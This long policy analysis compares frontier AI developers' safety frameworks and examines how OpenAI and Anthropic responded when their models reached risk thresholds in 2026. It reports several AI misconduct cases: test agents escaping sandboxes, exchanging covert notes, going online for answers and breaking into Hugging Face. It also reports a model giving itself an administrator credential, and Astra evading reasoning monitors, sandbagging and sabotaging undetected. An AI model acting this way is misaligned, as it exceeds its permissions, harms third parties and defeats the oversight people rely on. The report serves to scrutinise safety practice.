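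Public acknowledgment probably restrains OpenAI most, because outsiders can see whether it has happened and the company would have to defend itself to customers and governments. The framework sets no deadline for the acknowledgment and does not explicitly say whether it must come before any adjustment, though the wording of OpenAI's announcement suggests that it would.

Requiring safeguards to be more protective than the rival's sets only a low minimum, because almost any safeguard meets it if the rival has none. The condition would, however, stop two companies that both followed this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, so the most reckless developer outside the arrangement would set the minimum for both. OpenAI must share evidence that it remains above that minimum, but it does not specify with whom.

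When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it already considers "the baseline risk from other deployments," including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their protections. This part of the framework may matter more than the four conditions, which do not apply to that ordinary judgment. OpenAI could conclude that a weaker safeguard is sufficient because similar models are already available, without declaring that it has changed its requirements. It is hard to tell from outside whether it has ever done so. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its September statement on Astra.

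Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, responded to the 2025 changes by warning that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI says it wrote the condition about staying more protective to avoid such a race. Both have a point, because the condition keeps OpenAI from matching the worst developer, but every other developer can also see from it that OpenAI's requirements can fall. Still, OpenAI's requirements apply unless it adjusts them, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its rivals' position.

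### The Frontier Governance Framework and the unfinished rewrite

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two documents overlap, but the new one also covers some smaller disasters and some dangers that the older one leaves out.

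OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which restores part of a subject OpenAI dropped in 2025. The company has not finished setting thresholds for manipulation and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. The framework also has a loss-of-control category for models that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down.

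Most categories have three tiers. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. The loss-of-control tiers are newer, and a model reaches the second of them if it performs broadly like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

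If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will delay the model's release until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve further development and internal use. OpenAI does not put a number on "acceptable" risk. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the document contains no instruction to halt development at the highest tier and no clause that lowers requirements because of a rival.

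Its main addition is a record others can check, in which OpenAI must explain why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI must review the document at least once a year and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee those changes. The Preparedness Framework also has a changelog, but no such deadline.

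OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had just concluded that Astra might be Critical. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when such models were hypothetical.

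The break-in exposed a weakness in rules that focus on release, because the model had not been released. OpenAI wrote that the new approach would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It had already begun to require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework, so the April 2025 text still seems to be in force, alongside stricter practices described in separate posts. Those practices may protect people better than the old text does, but until OpenAI adds them to the framework, it can drop them without amending that document.

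### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The other developers differ in how firmly they promise to halt development when safeguards are not ready. The documents compared here date from 2025 unless otherwise noted, and companies revise them often.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The company runs early warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. In the first version, from May 2024, it wrote that if safeguards were not ready by the time a model reached a level, it would pause deployment or development or take further steps, such as more precise testing. In 2025 it wrote that its response may involve such a pause, which allows it to continue without breaking its promise. But in September 2025 it also extended its safety reviews to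 cover large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

Google DeepMind also warns that it may follow its protocols only if other developers adopt similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind does not have to confirm that a particular rival has been reckless, announce a change or remain safer than that rival. When a model sets off an alert, internal councils, including the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response.

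Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, is more explicit about stopping. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the danger, Meta promises to stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. If a model would significantly help such an attack without making it possible, Meta will not release the model until it has reduced the risk. A leadership team decides whether to approve development or release, or to ask for more tests and protections.

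"Uniquely" limits Meta's promise. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, and Meta has no duty to stop on that ground. Rivals' conduct therefore affects whether Meta's model crosses the threshold at all. Rivals cannot shift OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons in this way, because it is tied to the tools of 2021.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025. It is unusual in setting numerical conditions for release. One is that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted biological or chemical information. Another is that it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. An outsider can check a number far more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize," but a limit that tolerates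 lying in almost half the cases asks little of the company.

These conditions do not depend on what rivals do, but they are not a promise to halt development. A developer could still use a model that failed the test for release to help build its successor. xAI lists temporarily shutting down a system among the steps it could take in an emergency, and it assigns particular risks to named "risk owners" inside the company.

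In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops the Intern models, published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework sets yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark intolerable danger. It recommends that developers strengthen safeguards and control who can use a model if it crosses a yellow line, and suspend deployment, development or both if it crosses a red line. Because the framework is meant for developers in general as well as for the laboratory's own testing, it does not specify who inside a company would order the suspension.

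Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, made a stronger promise on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and others in agreeing not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, so the promise has little force until a company publishes them. Of the Western frameworks compared here, only OpenAI's and Meta's still explicitly require the company to stop development, and both do so only at their highest risk level.

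| Developer and version | What triggers action | Must development wait, or only release? | Does rivals' conduct matter? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For its promises to delay, a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research | Both, but only in two situations | Yes; it must have a clear lead, or its competitors must have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if the decision rests largely on marginal risk |
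| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Release at High; development too at Critical | Yes; it may lower requirements under four conditions, and also weighs rivals' models in ordinary decisions | Chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An early warning that a model is nearing a Critical Capability Level | Either may go on hold | Yes; it may follow its protocols only if others adopt similar ones | Internal safety and compliance councils |
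| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help toward a catastrophic attack, or uniquely enabling one | Release in the first case; development too in the second | Yes, through the word "uniquely" | A leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Failure to meet set scores on safety tests | Release | Not in the scores it sets | Company management, with risk owners for particular dangers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Crossing a yellow or red line | Controlled release at yellow; suspension of release, development or both at red | Not in the definitions of its zones | Left to each developer |

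## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest cyber threshold?

OpenAI paused some of its work on a model called Astra, strengthened the safeguards around it and released it on September 3, 2026. That was four weeks after the company first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI had already begun to slow down in July, after other models of its own escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the written rule.

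### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the models off the internet. It also switched off many of the protections it uses in its products, because those protections would have masked how capable the models were.

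The models worked as agents, taking many steps without supervision, and rarely gave up. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents found flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes shared. They used the service to leave one another notes and to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed in their notes were among those 198.

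Between July 10 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving notes and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to similar behavior in an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

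Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and announced two days later that its models were responsible. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. Most of the public information about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

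Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, might have caught the agents. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the research model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

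OpenAI believes its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June they let the run continue.

The slowdown began with this incident. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was imposing strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity." It had paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and then reviewed each one before letting it resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI took these first steps more than two weeks before it reached any conclusion about Astra.

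### What the Critical rule required

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if, with no human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

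The framework was much less specific about what should happen next. It still required OpenAI to halt until the company had specified Critical safeguards, which it had not yet done. OpenAI had written only that its approach must work against malicious people, inside or outside the company, and against a model that misbehaved on its own. The example safeguards in the framework's appendix were for the High level.

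OpenAI therefore had to write much of the standard in August, while its researchers waited to resume work on the model that had to meet it. That is a bad time to set a safety standard, because every extra requirement visibly delays the company's own product. But the framework calls for extra safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, so the company at least had grounds to act on a suspicion.

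OpenAI quickly paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also arranged for government agencies and some AI safety organizations to test the model. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

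But OpenAI paused only part of Astra's development. Work that met the new controls could continue, and on August 18 the company reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for its research. Read literally, the rule to halt until the safeguards were specified would have stopped all development of the model for at least part of that time. The narrower pause can be defended on safety grounds, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to test the safeguards. It also shows how much room the rule left for interpretation the first time it applied.

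### What stopped, and for how long

The table collects OpenAI's statements from July 21 to September 1. The last column is a judgment based on the timing and the reasons the company gave.

| Work affected | What OpenAI did | When it resumed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Paused them immediately after the incident | Case by case; some still needed changes in late August | The incident |
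| Reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release | Paused it | After two weeks | Probably the incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | August 28 | Both |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused it from August 7 | As each piece of work met the requirements; many had not by August 18 | The Critical rule |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on September 1 | Unclear |

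OpenAI did not say when the hold on its largest run began, but it wrote that the hold lasted longer than the two-week pause. If the hold began after OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on July 20, it lasted less than six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total for either. It moved staff onto security, safety and alignment. Some research stayed paused while engineers moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

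OpenAI did publish one figure, an estimate that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it. The system starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

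OpenAI's percentage applies only to the inference being monitored, so Constantin's description, "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine," overstates it. If half of a company's computing power went to monitored inference, monitoring would take another 10% of the total. A workload made up entirely of monitored inference would need six days of computing for every five days of work. Monitoring uses a substantial amount of computing power for as long as it continues, but by itself it slows progress much less than a pause does.

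OpenAI also changed how it handles alerts. It aims to issue one within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, responders had decided they did not need to stop the run. Under the new procedure, they would have needed positive evidence that it was safe to continue.

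### How OpenAI justified going ahead

On August 26 OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. The company was using smaller training runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Two days later it restarted the largest run. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained that the new safety and security requirements for the training environment were now in place.

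Outsiders can do little to check that reason. OpenAI's statement didn't include results from the smaller runs or any score that the models had to reach before the large run could restart. It did report encouraging tests of Astra itself. In one, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI had designed this test around a failure it already understood, and the large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

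If OpenAI had published the kind of safety documentation it proposed a month later, outsiders could have judged whether the evidence for restarting was good enough.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. These examples cover only a few systems, while the threshold refers to "many", so OpenAI seems to have chosen the stricter rating despite some doubt.

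OpenAI released Astra despite the rating because it judged that its safeguards now sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters to catch what the model did not refuse, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. It also extended its monitoring for misbehavior to every customer use of Astra involving tools. The company warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

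Monitoring a model's written reasoning became a less reliable safeguard with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had mostly done this on instruction and that it broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor overall. That is a fair defense of the release, but if future models continue this trend, OpenAI's monitoring will catch less, and its framework does not specify the minimum it must catch.

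### Did the threshold work, or did the safeguards come too late?

OpenAI has given different accounts of why it slowed down. According to Fortune, it told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to secure its training systems. For the early stoppages, the dates fit the later explanation better. The Critical rule more clearly explains the measures specific to Astra, including the extra monitoring, the strictest security controls and some of the delay before release.

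OpenAI's supporters can point out that the rule changed the company's behavior when complying was expensive. OpenAI found the danger before releasing the model and told the public within a day, without waiting for certainty. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). Without the threshold, managers could have treated the same test results as good news about the product.

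According to the same article, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. One of the models that misbehaved in July was closely related to Astra, though Astra itself took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another model from Astra's family used material left by earlier agents to create an administrator credential for itself.

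The research model behind most of the break-in may have met the Critical definition. Its agents had the general goal of solving their tasks, and they devised and carried out an attack on another company's live systems that no person had planned. It may not have qualified, because many agents pooled their work, they had unusually large amounts of computing power, and Hugging Face may not count as a "hardened" target. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had placed at the Critical level. If the research model did qualify, OpenAI crossed its highest cyber threshold without noticing, and the framework's strictest rule did not take effect until a later model.

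This exposes a gap in the rule's if-then form. OpenAI had to test a model to learn whether it was Critical, and it ran the test with protections switched off, so the most dangerous moment came before the rule could apply. A developer can close this gap by assuming before testing that a new model might be at the next level up, and securing the test environment for that level.

The incident also differs from the timing problem described earlier, in which a company cannot build its safeguards fast enough. Much of this failure came from a decision about where safeguards were needed. OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to internal tests, partly because they would have interfered with measuring the models' ability. Better sandboxes and wider monitoring, however, did take weeks to build.

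The threshold seems to have worked as a check on Astra's release but failed to provide protection during testing. The release check worked partly because the break-in had led OpenAI to start securing its research systems more than two weeks before August 7. Without the break-in, the company would probably have needed a longer pause for Astra or accepted weaker safeguards.

### The safeguards of November 2026

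Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The company also had its strongest models attack its new training environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published eight weeks after the large run restarted, describes how these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

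On November 18 OpenAI set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models, so OpenAI now combines them with monitoring, as EconoTimes reported. During research, OpenAI trains models offline and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞. When employees start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors every internal use that involves tools. For release, it adds protections against customer misuse.

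The 35-second stop starts only when someone gives the order. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, a serious alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had another 30 minutes to investigate. If those targets still apply, an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone had to stop it. The automatic stop removes that delay when a model reaches the internet, but agents that secretly exchanged notes inside the closed environment, as they did in May, might still be able to keep working for an hour.

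## What did Anthropic do when its models reached its thresholds?

In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached its biological weapons threshold. In April 2026 it restricted another model over its hacking ability, although its policy has no threshold for hacking. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That declaration called for more record-keeping, testing and outside review, but not a pause.

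### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The biological weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models.

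Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could deploy or even store a model only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far from every threshold, or if it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough from the thresholds, so the model needed the safeguards whether or not it had actually reached one.

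The main safeguards are classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous conversations. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them, pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and protects the model's weights with extra security controls. It had all this ready when it released Opus 4, so it never had to use the pause rule.

The safeguards later proved weaker than Anthropic had thought. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. It raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low," according to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Making release depend on safeguards gives little protection if the developer doesn't keep checking that they work.

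### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organizations access, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. This gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy required this. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cybersecurity, for which OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic was using its general freedom to be more cautious than its policy requires, a freedom it had spelled out in a revision five days earlier.

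The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

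Anthropic had therefore stopped limiting who could use the model and instead limited what they could use it for. That may have been safe enough. But the policy had no cyber threshold, so it set no standard for the new safeguards, and outsiders could not tell whether nine weeks was too short.

Limiting a release also does little to slow research inside the company. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2," that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly either. The automated research threshold is meant to address the danger from such internal models.

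### What counts as automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold applies in principle to any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, because models are probably strongest there, progress is easier to measure, and faster AI research could quickly lead to dangerous progress in the other fields.

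Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, even if the models still cannot replace the staff. For that, all of these conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capability to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
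- The new rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A company moving at double the rate would multiply its effective compute by nine twice in one year, for a total factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Its effective compute would double about every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8.

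Most of that gain would have to come from better algorithms, because AI researchers can improve software much faster than anyone can build data centers. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in one year, which would ordinarily take three years.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the researchers themselves would have to speed up even more. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In a simple model where computing power and labor matter equally and only labor increases, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labor.

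Cotra's full range is four to nine times, which rises to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12 times. The closeness of the two figures is suggestive, but the calculation is very simple, and people judge their own productivity poorly. It still shows why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress.

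In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition so that AI does not meet the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. Suppose, with invented figures, that effective compute used to grow ninefold a year. Now that the easy ideas have run out, it would grow only threefold a year without AI, but with AI it still grows ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since ninefold growth would otherwise take two years, but no faster than it was before.

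That choice fits the threshold's purpose of identifying the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It also means Anthropic could come to rely on AI for half its progress, as in this example, without meeting the threshold. The company concedes that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize."

### The August report and the factor of two

METR had found fault with Anthropic's evidence on automated research before. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no." It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.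 METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

By August, Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best task-based tests to measure how far they were from the threshold. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. In the public report, it said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

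The unredacted report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

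METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not, so Anthropic may have been right. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and the public version suggested a margin that the company was not confident it had.

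### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had to warn investors about risks to the business. On October 26 it wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it had occurred. On November 2 it amended the filing to say that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research.

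On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

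The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| METR's estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
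| Overall judgment, which also draws on unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

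Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that steady progress with a single jump at Mythos could explain the data from released models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much less plausible, and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Anyone who tracks only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

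METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

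These figures do not settle whether Anthropic had met its own definition. If its pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Today's pace would be about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2), short of the doubling the definition also requires here. If the pace has tripled, which METR considers possible, the same calculation gives 2.1, which meets the requirement. The definition also concerns AI capability overall, while METR measured well-specified tasks and is unsure how closely its results track wider ability.

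Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra based this on comparing the current pace with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much. By that comparison alone, METR's central estimate is high enough to cross the threshold.

On November 9 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The company did not think the model met the threshold or was close to replacing the research staff. The next day, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

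Judging by forecasts can give a company time to build safeguards. Benchmark scores reflect research already done, so a company that waits for them may not act until well after the acceleration has begun. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the evidence it did not let METR publish.

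### What the declaration obliged Anthropic to do

Williams and Freund explain that when Anthropic meets this threshold, its policy commits it to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy does not require a pause. The goals include ambitious research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, comprehensive records of AI development, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. Some of these tests involve examining the model's internals, and others involve trying to provoke it into misbehaving. Anthropic had already met its goal on finding jailbreaks.

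The most demanding new duty is outside review. It applies when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic must then give each part of the report to at least one independent reviewer, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. It must also ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the public redactions are reasonable.

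It is unclear whether the declaration triggered that duty. The duty applies only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had just written that Mythos 5.2 had not. Anthropic could therefore argue that none of its existing models qualifies. METR's review of the August report shows that Anthropic sometimes allows such scrutiny before its policy requires it, but a voluntary review is easier to limit or stop.

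Anthropic also left open whether it would delay any work. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The six-week delay to its next model, reported on November 30 in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), was voluntary.

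### The dispute over the redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions, but it warned that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

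Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings. The company responded more fully in a December 4 letter to a UK parliamentary committee, in which White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White defended the redactions, saying the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

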